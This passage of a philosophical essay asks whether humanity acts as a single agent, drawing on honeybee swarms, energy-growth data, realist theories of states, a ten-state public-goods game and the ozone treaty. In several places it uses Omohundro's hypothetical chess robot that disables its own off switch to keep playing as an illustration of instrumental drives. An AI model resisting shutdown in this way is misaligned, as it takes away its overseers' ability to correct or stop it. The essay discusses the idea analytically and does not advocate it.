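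The scouts decide at the new site. When a scout there meets enough other scouts, a quorum that Seeley and his colleague Kirk Visscher put at around 20 to 30, she flies back and starts preparing the swarm to leave. They tested this by putting five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and met fewer others in any one box, and the swarm took much longer to leave. *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis*, which compares wasps with bees, describes the departure. Scouts run over the cluster making short, rising pulses of sound, then push through it in zigzags, and within a few minutes the whole swarm is in the air. Other scouts streak through it to show the way.

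In another of Seeley's experiments, swarms had five boxes to choose from, only one of which was roomy enough to be ideal. They chose it in four out of five trials.

### Why the colony passes as an agent

The swarm can choose a site without any scout comparing the sites. Most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*. The swarm still appears to meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. The number of scouts committed to each site represents how good that site is, the scouts' preference for roomy hollows is its motivation, and the swarm acts by flying to the chosen site.

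It also does well on Dennett's test. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* explains that ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also choose nests collectively, but by a different mechanism. A scout slowly leads a recruit to the site, and she waits longer before recruiting if the site is poor. Once enough ants are recruiting for a site, the scouts start carrying the others there, which is quicker. Each species needs its own mechanical explanation, but for both we can predict that a colony will usually move to the best site its scouts have found.

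The swarm avoids the trouble Ann, Ben and Cara had choosing a room. Scouts disagree because they have seen different sites, but they judge sites by nearly the same standard, so further visits bring them closer to agreement. The committee members could have inspected all three rooms together and still wanted different ones.

A market also feeds a city, but we didn't conclude that it wants to. The colony differs in why its parts behave as they do. Traders sell bread because it pays them, whereas scouts dance and beep because colonies whose scouts did so found better homes and left more descendants.

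### Where the colony's drives come from

The same history explains why a colony seems to have Omohundro's drives. Guard bees die stinging a bear, and foragers bring in far more nectar than the colony eats in summer. Colonies with too few guards lost their honey to robbers, and those that stored too little starved in winter. Both kinds left few descendants, so today's colonies come from those that guarded and hoarded.

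This is a selection effect, and it doesn't require the colony to work out what honey is for. If a beekeeper adds empty comb to a strong hive in a good summer, the bees keep filling it well beyond their winter needs, and she takes the surplus. The robot that wanted only 500 games would have stopped. Still, the hoarding exists only because it helped whole colonies survive and reproduce, so it belongs to the colony in a way that a chess club's reserve may not belong to the club. Humanity could have drives of this kind only if it had a similar history.

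### When many individuals become one

Biologists call the merging of separate living things into a new, larger one an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, the parts can then replicate only within the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* also requires that the parts depend on one another, share "common reproductive goals" and have little conflict among themselves. Animals, whose cells descend from cells that once lived alone, meet these conditions. Honeybee colonies very nearly meet them, since a worker can't found a colony and a queen without workers dies.

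Close kinship helps explain why the colony has so little conflict. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with one male for life. A worker in such a colony is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as she would be to her own offspring, so she loses nothing genetically by raising siblings instead. If her mother had mated with two males, her average relatedness to her siblings would fall from a half to three eighths, and she would have to raise four siblings to match three offspring of her own. Honeybee queens now mate with a dozen or more males, but this began only after workers had become committed to helping.

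Even a honeybee colony has some conflict. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* discusses the suggestion that the superorganism includes only the matters on which members agree, such as gathering food, and excludes those they fight over, such as how much food goes to male and female brood. Humanity could likewise be called one organism on matters where nobody disagrees, perhaps deflecting an asteroid. But the paper also finds that conflict over one trait can harm another that all members agree on. For example, villagers who all want a well may dig a bad one, or none, because they disagree about whose field it should water.

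Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that humanity has already been through several of these transitions. It identifies a transition by three features, taken from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry: smaller things come to replicate only as part of a larger one, they divide the labour, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise. On this account, farming, cities and industry each brought a transition. The Pirahã people of the Amazon can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food, but city dwellers can't survive alone any more than one of their cells could. If a nuclear explosion in space knocked out American electronics, mass death would follow in the United States, while the Pirahã would hardly notice.

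This is good evidence of interdependence, and humanity clearly has the division of labour and the libraries, but it lacks the first mark. A New Yorker relies on millions of strangers to stay alive, yet she has children of her own, who may grow up anywhere, and most of her neighbours have no genetic stake in them. Selection still acts on people as individuals, and they still have the conflicting interests that bees have mostly lost.

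### A planet without rivals

Humanity also lacks competitors of its own kind. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins raised a similar problem for the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's proposal that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. Dawkins answered that bodies regulate themselves because badly regulated bodies died out. The Earth could have acquired the same ability in this way only if there had been many planets, most of them now dead, and the successful ones had reproduced. He also pointed out that an organism that used energy to make a gas for the planet's benefit would be at a disadvantage to neighbours that didn't.

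The objection applies fully to humanity, so humanity can't have inherited a survival drive as the colony did. The biologist Ford Doolittle has suggested a partial answer, that something without offspring can still gradually acquire features that help it last, simply by lasting. This may be possible, but the process is weak when there is only one example, and we could hardly distinguish it from luck.

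However, Dawkins's objection applies only to drives produced by selection. The chess robot had no ancestors and got its drives by reasoning, and a humanity that had a goal and could plan might get them the same way. The objection also doesn't rule out selection among humanity's parts.

Past societies are the obvious parts to consider, because there were thousands and many disappeared. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves. Customs often spread because they benefit the communities that adopt them, and customs that badly damage a community tend to vanish when it loses to others. On this view, today's societies inherited their customs from ones that defended themselves and gathered resources. For example, farmers displaced foragers across much of the world partly because there were more of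 them, even though early farmers were often in worse health. If nearly every society has inherited such customs, humanity as a whole might behave as if it had the drives too.

I think this reply works for societies but mostly fails for humanity. Selection among societies favours whatever helps one society outlast its neighbours, even if it endangers everyone. For example, a readiness to build large armies may have preserved the states that had it without making the species safer. Similarly, cells that outgrow their neighbours in a body can form a tumour. Selection among societies also weakens as they merge into one worldwide system, because there is no healthier rival to replace that system if a custom ruins it.

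### An economy hungry for energy

Resource acquisition is the drive that humanity seems to show most clearly. In 2020 Nate Hagens, a former investment manager who writes about energy, argued that people organise themselves into companies and nations to make a financial surplus, which takes energy, and that together they form a "mindless" superorganism hungry for more energy. The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall trace this to farming. In 2013 they compared people who lived off grain with the ants and termites that grow fungus, and argued that in both cases groups that divided their labour and produced a surplus expanded at the expense of others, whether or not their members were better off.

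The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett has proposed something close to a law. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, state it as

*E* = *λW*, where *W* = ∫ *Y* d*t*

*E* is the rate at which the world uses energy now, *Y* is its yearly output after inflation, and *W* is all the output it has ever produced. The estimate of *λ* from 1980 to 2017 data is 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars, at 2010 prices. The figures imply that *W* had reached about 3,400 trillion dollars by 2017. Multiplying that by 5.9 gives about 20,000 gigawatts, roughly the world's energy use at the time.

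They compare civilization to a growing child. Most of what she eats keeps her going, but a little makes her bigger, and then she needs more food. In the same way, output adds roads and cities that need energy from then on. Each further trillion dollars of output would permanently raise the world's energy use by 5.9 gigawatts, or about what six large power stations produce. The formula implies that energy use grows at the rate *λY*/*E*, so greater efficiency, meaning more output from each unit of energy, makes energy use grow faster.

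The fit is worse after 2010. The relation implies that energy use should have grown by 2.40% a year between 2010 and 2017, but it grew by 1.60%. Garrett and colleagues say the reason is unknown and suggest that it may be errors in measuring energy use or inflation. The formula also has a more basic problem. Because *W* never shrinks, energy use should rise in every year in which the world produces anything, but it fell by about 4% in 2020, during the pandemic. The ratio may also look steady partly because both quantities are large totals that grow smoothly at about 2% a year, and the ratio of two such totals changes slowly whether or not they are connected.

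Even if Garrett's relation fit the data perfectly, it would be a poor argument that humanity is an agent, because it would predict humanity's energy use without reference to a goal. Hagens concedes this when he calls his superorganism mindless. But something mindless can still have a general tendency to grow, as a beehive's honey store does, and we can look for that tendency in the data.

### Energy, efficiency and births

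World energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, slightly less than the average for the previous decade, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the agency's total as 655 exajoules. That is an average of about 21,000 gigawatts, or 2,500 watts per person, about 25 times what a human body runs on. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the growth at 1.7%, with every major source at a record high. Qazinform's *Renewables lead global energy growth for first time* reports that the institute's total is lower, at just over 600 exajoules, and that fossil fuels supplied 86% of it.

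Both growth rates are well below the 2.4% a year that Garrett and colleagues used in their projections. Over ten years, growth of 2.4% a year adds 27% to energy use, while growth of 1.3% adds 14%.

World output grew by 3.1% in 2025, so the energy used per dollar of output fell by nearly 2%. This alone doesn't count against a drive to acquire energy, since Omohundro expected his robot both to use resources efficiently and to acquire more of them. Regional differences are more informative. The IEA found that energy demand rose by 2.9% in Africa but fell by 0.1% in the European Union, despite a cold winter in Europe. If there were a general drive to acquire energy, we would expect rich regions, which can most easily afford it, to keep taking more. But the evidence is mixed, because demand rose by 2.1% in the United States, high gas prices held back European industry, and Europeans import many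 goods that other regions use energy to make.

The Indian figures are clearer evidence of what people want energy for. Growth in India slowed to about 1%, largely because a strong, early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and for pumping water onto fields. People wanted cool rooms and watered crops, and when the weather provided them, they used less energy than they otherwise would have. Bees, by contrast, keep collecting nectar even when they have enough, as long as they have spare comb.

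Birth rates are also hard to reconcile with a general drive to grow. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself, which had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They estimate world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman, against a replacement rate of about 2.20 (Qazinform, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*). The United Nations estimates 2.23, and the difference is within the margin of error. The trend is clearer, since fertility has been falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories the economists studied. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, almost three decades earlier than in the UN's main projection.

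Their tentative explanation is that modern life makes it expensive to raise a third child and easy to have none. Those reasons matter to couples, but a superorganism whose goal was growth would presumably favor the third child. Hagens could reply that his superorganism feeds on energy, and that fewer people might each use more of it. That is possible, but much of the growth in total output so far has come from population growth. In Garrett and colleagues' data for 1980 to 2017, population grew by 1.38% a year and output per person by 1.46%. If the population starts to shrink, output per person will have to grow faster to keep total output rising at the same rate.

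### Whose wants drive the growth

Growth might not always depend on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so companies supply coffee to people whose wages can buy it. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of the work, people could lose their wages and their leverage while the economy went on growing. This could happen even if the economy had no goal, as long as firms and governments replaced people with machines because their rivals were doing so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption.

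For now, members' own reasons seem the best of the four explanations for rising energy use. They account for the effects of the weather and fit the fall in births, and most of the energy goes, directly or through industry, to things people buy. Competition among the parts probably adds a lot. For example, data centres accounted for about half the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, and companies may be building some of them mainly because they fear falling behind. Selection among past societies may help explain why so many societies prize growth, but it is too slow to explain why demand rises more in one year than in another.

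A goal held by humanity as a whole explains the least. Humanity came closest to a collective decision about energy at the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, where nearly 200 governments agreed to double the rate at which the world improves its energy efficiency. According to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*, the target is 4% a year by 2030, and the world is well short of it.

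## States and the ozone treaty: parts that compete, and one case of acting together

Nearly 200 governments made the promise in Dubai, and no higher authority can make them keep it. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a government over states *anarchy*. Structural realists, also called neorealists, argue that anarchy pushes every state to protect itself and gather power, whatever else it wants. This is close to Omohundro's argument. If the realists are right, the largest parts of humanity have the drives he describes even if humanity as a whole has none, and those drives may keep the parts from acting together.

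### Why realists expect states to seek power

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who founded the school, assumed in 1979 that states seek to ensure their survival. Their other aims may vary endlessly, but a state that no longer exists can't achieve any of them. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, lists the five assumptions from which John Mearsheimer drew a bolder conclusion in 2001:

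- There is no government over governments.
- Great powers can all hurt one another.
- No state can be certain what the others intend.
- Survival is a great power's primary goal, because everything else it wants depends on it.
- Great powers are rational, so they think strategically about both near and distant consequences.

Mearsheimer infers that the safest state is the strongest one, so each great power will try to dominate its own region if it can and stop others from dominating theirs. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), he says that states in Waltz's theory aim to be only somewhat more powerful than their likely rivals, and that Waltz never recommends war to gain that advantage. Waltz thought states had seldom gained from war since 1789.

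Omohundro and the realists both treat survival as a means to other goals. Omohundro's chess robot stays on because it can't play chess while switched off, and a state guards its borders because a conquered state can't run its own schools or courts. Anarchy meets Omohundro's condition that nothing easily counteracts the drives, because nobody can restrain a great power the way police restrain a human sociopath. Mearsheimer adds the danger that states pose to one another. Two states that want only to be safe may arm against each other because neither can see what the other intends, and both may end up poorer and no safer.

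Omohundro also required one stable goal, and Waltz admits that real states don't have one. In a reply to his critics in Keohane's *Neorealism and Its Critics* (1986), he says that the state is "not a unitary and purposive actor" and that its many goals are often vague and inconsistent. He assumed otherwise only to build a theory, as economists assume that firms maximise profit. A realist could answer that survival serves almost any goal, so it hardly matters which goal a state has. But this works only if its rulers need the state to be independent. Slenzok mentions Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and the communist rulers of Eastern Europe during the Cold War, who relied on Moscow to stay in power.

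Slenzok also objects that realists ignore what states give up for security. People need health for nearly everything they do, but they don't give up everything else for a little more of it. Likewise, each extra tank adds less to a country's safety than the one before, and the money could have paid for something else. The chess robot disabled its switch only because the games it expected to save outnumbered the games it would miss. A great power with nuclear weapons is already fairly safe, and trying to dominate a region is extremely expensive. Of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses, those by Napoleon's France, Germany (twice) and Japan ended in disaster. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were weak.

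Slenzok concludes that states would behave as Mearsheimer predicts only if their leaders valued security above everything else. This is a good objection to the claim that great powers will always try to dominate, but a much weaker one to Waltz's claim that states usually take care to survive.

### A state that ended itself

Companies often agree to be bought, and the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states might also do better by merging. If so, the wish to stay independent doesn't follow from anarchy alone. In a 2023 reply that Slenzok quotes, Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that firms exist to make money for their owners, but political entities "exist in order to exist", so states will never consider merging.

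Czechoslovakia seems to be a counterexample. Heimann's *Czechoslovakia* traces the state from its founding on 28 October 1918 to its "pre-meditated extinction" at midnight on 31 December 1992. The elections of June 1992 brought Václav Klaus to power in the Czech half and Vladimír Mečiar in the Slovak half. Klaus wanted rapid market reform under a strong federal government, while Mečiar wanted slower reform and sovereignty for Slovakia. They couldn't agree how to govern together, so they negotiated a separation, and the federal parliament voted in November to dissolve the country. Opinion polls suggested that most people in both halves opposed the split, but the leaders never held a referendum.

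Mearsheimer's theory is mainly about great powers, which Czechoslovakia was not. But the Soviet Union was one, and Bunce notes in *Peaceful versus Violent State Dismemberment* that its republics also agreed to end it. Both states had armies that could have fought to hold them together, as happened in Yugoslavia, which broke up in war at about the same time.

A realist might reply that the Czech and Slovak nations survived. Mearsheimer's later work bases the survival of states on nationalism, and on that view the Slovak nation gained by getting its own state. But then the nation has the survival drive, and the state is just a tool it can replace. The reply also seems to treat several meanings of survival as if they were the same, which *Making sense of survival* criticizes neorealists for doing.

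The two new republics separated because their leaders wanted different things, so they weren't copies with a common goal. That rules out another defence, based on Bostrom's point that an agent can let one copy of itself go if another will pursue the same goal.

States therefore commonly protect themselves, but this depends on whether the people who run them still find them useful. The leaders of Czechoslovakia's two halves could dissolve it once it became an obstacle to them. Although states can't dissolve humanity by a vote, their actions can harm it without anyone having voted for that result.

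### Ten states and a shared bill

Suppose each of ten states can pay 5 to give every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. The payment might go towards cleaner air or watching for new diseases. If all ten pay, each receives 10, spends 5 and gains 5. If none pays, each gets 0. But a state's best choice looks like this:

| Number of other states that pay | Result if it pays | Result if it doesn't |
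|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 4 if it doesn't pay. A single agent controlling all ten treasuries would spend 50 and receive 100. Ten separate agents, each looking after its own resources, spend nothing and together miss a gain of 50. An observer who saw only the total might call the group reckless, even though each member was careful. The five countries in Jørgensen and colleagues' model, which uses made-up numbers, had the same problem, and each polluted three times as much as was best for them jointly.

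The states might do better if they faced the same choice every year. Each could cooperate for as long as all the others did, and stop for good if anyone cheated. A state that cheated would gain 4 in the first year, by getting 9 instead of 5, and would lose 5 in every later year. Cheating would therefore leave it worse off unless it cared very little about the future.

The economist Scott Barrett, who set out a theory of environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), doubts that such a threat would be credible when many states are involved. If one state cheats, the other nine can go on paying and get 4 each, or carry out the threat and get 0. They will be tempted to forgive, and the cheat can predict this. The states need a punishment they would still want to carry out after one of them had cheated.

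### The semi-anarchic condition and the singleton

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no dependable way to solve problems like the ten-state game, especially when their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, so many will act for their own gain at others' expense, and a few would destroy civilization if they could.

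Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, we will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless we have sufficiently left this condition. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing whether any are black. A black ball might be a cheap weapon with which one angry person could destroy a city, or a technology that gives millions of people a reason to do something slightly harmful, where the combined harm is ruinous. His example of the second kind is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet much more than they do in ours. A catastrophe there would not require anyone to want it, just as no state in the ten-state game wants to miss the gain.

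A singleton has one decision-maker above all others, so it could avoid this kind of catastrophe. In the ten-state game, it would collect the 50. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006), it must also be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

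A singleton could exist without humanity acting through it. Sandberg, who thinks the semi-anarchic system makes humanity's autonomy questionable, points out that Bostrom doesn't define how a singleton would deliberate. A singleton might reduce risks well and still be thoroughly unvirtuous. If a dictator ruled the world, his wishes would guide the singleton's conduct, and we could explain that conduct by his goals without ascribing any to humanity.

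Waltz didn't want a world government either. In his reply to his critics, he cited Immanuel Kant's fear that it would stifle liberty, become a terrible despotism and finally collapse into chaos. Waltz distrusted any power that dominates all others, because whoever holds it can easily misuse it. If he is right, solving the ten-state game with a world government might leave most people worse off than leaving it unsolved.

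### Futures that nobody chooses

Unrestrained competition may decide the long-term future. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming, which harmed early farmers' health, is a past example. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

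Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that hardly anyone wants. States that coordinate could agree to avoid them. If defence were strong enough, a community could ignore its competitors, much as some islanders kept foraging as long as no farmers could reach them by sea.

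People don't always need a ruler to coordinate. Assadi retells Elinor Ostrom's account of Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen limited their licences in the 1970s and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved one along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishermen enforced these rules themselves.

States find it harder to act together because they can't easily commit to what they will do later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could save many lives by giving that country 60% of the land without fighting. But the extra land would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and his collaborators that could help, in which states that sign a treaty deposit money and lose it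 if they break the treaty. In the ten-state game, a deposit of more than 4 would be enough, provided the states trusted whoever held it.

Assadi also gives a formula for the minimum probability we should assign to an evolutionary future. It multiplies the probabilities that there will be no world government, that strong coordination won't arise if there is no world government, and that defence won't have a strong advantage if there is neither. Someone who puts each at one half gets 12.5%. To get below 1%, she would have to be about 80% sure that each safeguard will arise if the earlier ones don't, or 99% sure of one of them.

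The formula gives a minimum only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three safeguards are missing. That is open to doubt, because they are mostly missing now and people still have a good deal of choice. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this hurts their own economies. But this freedom may be temporary. We are far richer than survival requires, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every habit that puts people at a disadvantage. If growth eventually stops, competitive pressure may return.

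Preventing an evolutionary future also wouldn't necessarily make humanity an agent. On Assadi's definition, humanity would count as choosing its future if some group of people set the goals of the AI systems that later made the important decisions, even if everyone else had no say. If defence were strong enough, thousands of communities would each choose their own way of life without choosing anything together. Of the three safeguards, coordination among states comes closest to joint agency without a ruler. Assadi's global example is the campaign to protect the ozone layer.

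### How states saved the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

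The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but the large European producers did much less. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on the problem without committing to any cuts. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, leaving a hole that nobody had predicted.

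In September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer countries got an extra ten years. Scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, so the governments acted partly on a warning.

Countries that joined also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later to stop buying their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could keep making CFCs but would gradually lose its customers.

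China and India, where few people yet had refrigerators, still stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether and set up a fund through which rich countries would pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2009 Timor-Leste ratified the Montreal Protocol, which became the first United Nations treaty that every state had ratified.

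The treaty's scientific panel reports about every four years. According to its 2022 assessment, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances they agreed to ban. If they keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it by 2010. Scientists used air measurements to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

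### What the trade limits changed

In the ten-state game, a state gains 4 by not paying, so a penalty above 4 makes paying worthwhile. If the penalty is 5 and the nine others pay, a state gets 5 by paying and 4 by refusing.

But the ozone treaty had no police to collect a fixed penalty. Instead, states outside it lost trade, and the loss depended on how many countries had joined. Suppose a state that stays out loses 0.6 for every state that joins. If nine others have joined, it would lose 5.4, which is enough to make it join too. If only six have, it would lose 3.6, which isn't enough. The turning point is seven others, where the loss is 4.2. Cooperation unravels below that number, while above it every state still outside has a reason to join.

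Barrett gives this kind of explanation for the treaty's success. Before the trade limits, it was never in a country's interest to cooperate, but the limits changed that as long as enough other countries cooperated too. The threat was credible because members lost little by refusing to trade with a few outsiders and protected their own industries from cheap competition. Once nearly every country had joined, members hardly ever had to carry it out.

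The fund instead lowered the cost for poorer states. If richer states cover 4.5 of a poor state's cost of 5, the poor state spends 0.5 to receive 1 and needs no penalty. This fits what China and India did, though they also faced the trade limits.

The United States may never have been in the ten-state game. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if no other country took part, bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A state that expects to gain that much has reason to act alone, and also to want others to act, since foreign CFCs damage the same ozone.

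### Did humanity protect itself?

The ozone case is probably the best evidence that humanity can act as a unit. Scientists discovered a threat to everyone, governments agreed on a response, every state eventually joined, and the threat is receding. The treaty also has something like the internal decision structure that Peter French found in companies. When members tighten the limits on a gas they already control, they try to agree unanimously, but the treaty allows a two-thirds majority to bind them all, including those who voted against. They have always reached agreement without such a vote. Still, humanity has a procedure for deciding its position on ozone, which it lacks on most subjects.

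Barrett's account requires only that states follow their own interests under well-designed rules. Waltz would probably have agreed. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, published thirteen years after the Montreal agreement, he finds no sign that international institutions have led states to put international concerns above national ones.

To compare the two readings, we can look for cases where the interests of states differed from those of humanity. China and India had as much reason as anyone to want the ozone layer preserved, but they joined the treaty only after rich countries offered to pay. The United States led the effort and expected an enormous gain for itself. American manufacturers accepted international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that purely domestic limits would help their foreign rivals. All this fits Barrett's reading better than the idea that humanity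 had a goal that guided its parts.

His reading leaves out the diplomats who designed the good rules. They wrote the trade limits to bring in reluctant countries, and many of them sincerely wanted to protect everyone. To that extent, they were acting for humanity's sake. But they could do so without humanity having formed a goal, just as a lawyer can act for the sake of a child who has no plan of her own.

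The members of the treaty seem to have become a group agent with a narrow purpose. They have shared beliefs about the ozone layer, an agreed aim and the means to pursue it, so they meet List and Pettit's conditions about as well as a company does. Every state belongs, but the agent's narrow scope is a reason not to call it humanity. Like the chess program that compares only moves on a board, it can decide what to do about a list of gases but not whether to spend the money on vaccines instead, and it has no procedure for asking what else might destroy us.

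### Climate change and ice cream

If humanity had a general drive to protect itself, we would expect it to respond to other threats too. Climate policy has gone much worse, although polls find that most people want more action. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada withdrew from it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026.

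Barrett's account predicts this difference. A few dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Sunstein also reports an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. That estimate is old and probably undercounts the damage from warming, but it helps explain why the United States rejected Kyoto after pushing for the ozone treaty.

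The treaty's rules may matter as much to its success as its subject does. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. They used the same fund and similar trade limits, and most countries have since ratified the change. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with climate policies form a club and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In January 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement. The charge resembles his proposal but depends on how much carbon was emitted in making the product, not on whether the exporting country belongs to a club.

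Humanity's response to existential risk seems weaker still. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on ensuring that its own technologies don't destroy it. The international body that oversees the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The second comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because governments also fund biological security at home. But even a generous estimate of total spending would be small relative to what is at stake.

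Ord sees this as a sign of imprudence, but he also explains that protection from existential risk is a public good, so a country that pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people now alive, spread evenly among them. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so their share is worth about $4 billion, and their government has no selfish reason to pay the full cost. Future generations would benefit most, but they can't contribute.

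Billions of people bought ice cream, and most governments left the precautions to others, so low spending doesn't show that humanity as a whole valued ice cream more than its future. A country sometimes does pay for a precaution when its own benefit exceeds the full cost. The United States, for example, funds most of the world's search for dangerous asteroids.

### Duties without an agent

People often say that humanity has a duty to prevent such disasters. If humanity isn't an agent, it is hard to see how it could have such a duty, since a duty normally belongs to someone who can decide to fulfil it. Sandberg cites David Copp's thesis that a collective can be morally responsible even if none of its members is. This may be true of a state or a company, but humanity is much less organised.

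The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway carriage watch one man strangle another. They could easily stop him together, and any reasonable person would see that they should, so she thinks we can blame them as a group. In a harder case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. She holds them responsible for failing to organise themselves to reach a decision. By the same reasoning, humanity might be to blame for not creating a body able to deal with its largest risks.

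The best reply to Held is that individual duties cover everything in her cases. Each passenger should have stood up and called on the others to help. If one did so and nobody followed, we would blame only the others. Stephanie Collins argued in 2013 that people in such situations each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. The passengers can also see and speak to one another, which eight billion people can't do.

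Elizabeth Cripps bases collectivity on dependence rather than proximity. In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), she argues that people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to secure some fundamental interest, whether or not they recognise it. By this standard humanity is a collectivity, because everyone needs others' help to keep the climate liveable. She also thinks that people who together cause serious harm that they could foresee and avoid have a shared duty to organise and stop it, even if they don't yet form a collectivity.

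Depending on one another doesn't enable people to act together. The states in the ten-state game depend on one another completely and still get nothing. In practice, Cripps wants individuals to promote collective action, for instance by supporting better policies. They could have that duty even if humanity had no shared duty. She can answer that the shared duty explains the individual ones, because a person acting alone can do almost nothing about the climate. That seems to be an advantage of her view, although the harm we can prevent together might explain those duties equally well.

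Bill Wringe accepts that humanity isn't an agent but argues that it can still have duties. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he distinguishes between whoever has a duty and whoever the duty is addressed to. Humanity as a whole may have a duty to meet everyone's basic needs, but that duty is addressed to individual people, who can act on it. Similarly, we might say that a dead man's estate owes a debt, although only his executor can pay it.

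However, the law appoints an executor and specifies what she must pay, whereas nobody has appointed anyone to carry out humanity's duties. If only individuals can understand the duty, act on it or deserve blame for ignoring it, the duty of humanity seems to add little. Wringe could say that it identifies what individuals are all contributing to, which a list of separate duties would not. A shared aim could also do that, without requiring us to say that humanity owes anything.

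Holly Lawford-Smith rejects duties of this kind. In *What 'We'?* (2015), she argues that ascribing obligations to uncoordinated groups is a mistake and doesn't help individuals decide what to do. The most serious objection is that her view seems to reward disorganisation. If only organised groups have duties, the states in the ten-state game could escape theirs by refusing to set up a treaty, and the state that did most to block it would benefit along with the rest.

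She can reply that the state that blocked the treaty is itself an organised group, so we can blame it directly. On her view, some governments and manufacturers could have acted sooner between the warning of 1974 and the agreement of 1987, and they, rather than humanity, neglected a duty to the ozone layer.

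## An observer infers humanity's goal from what it does

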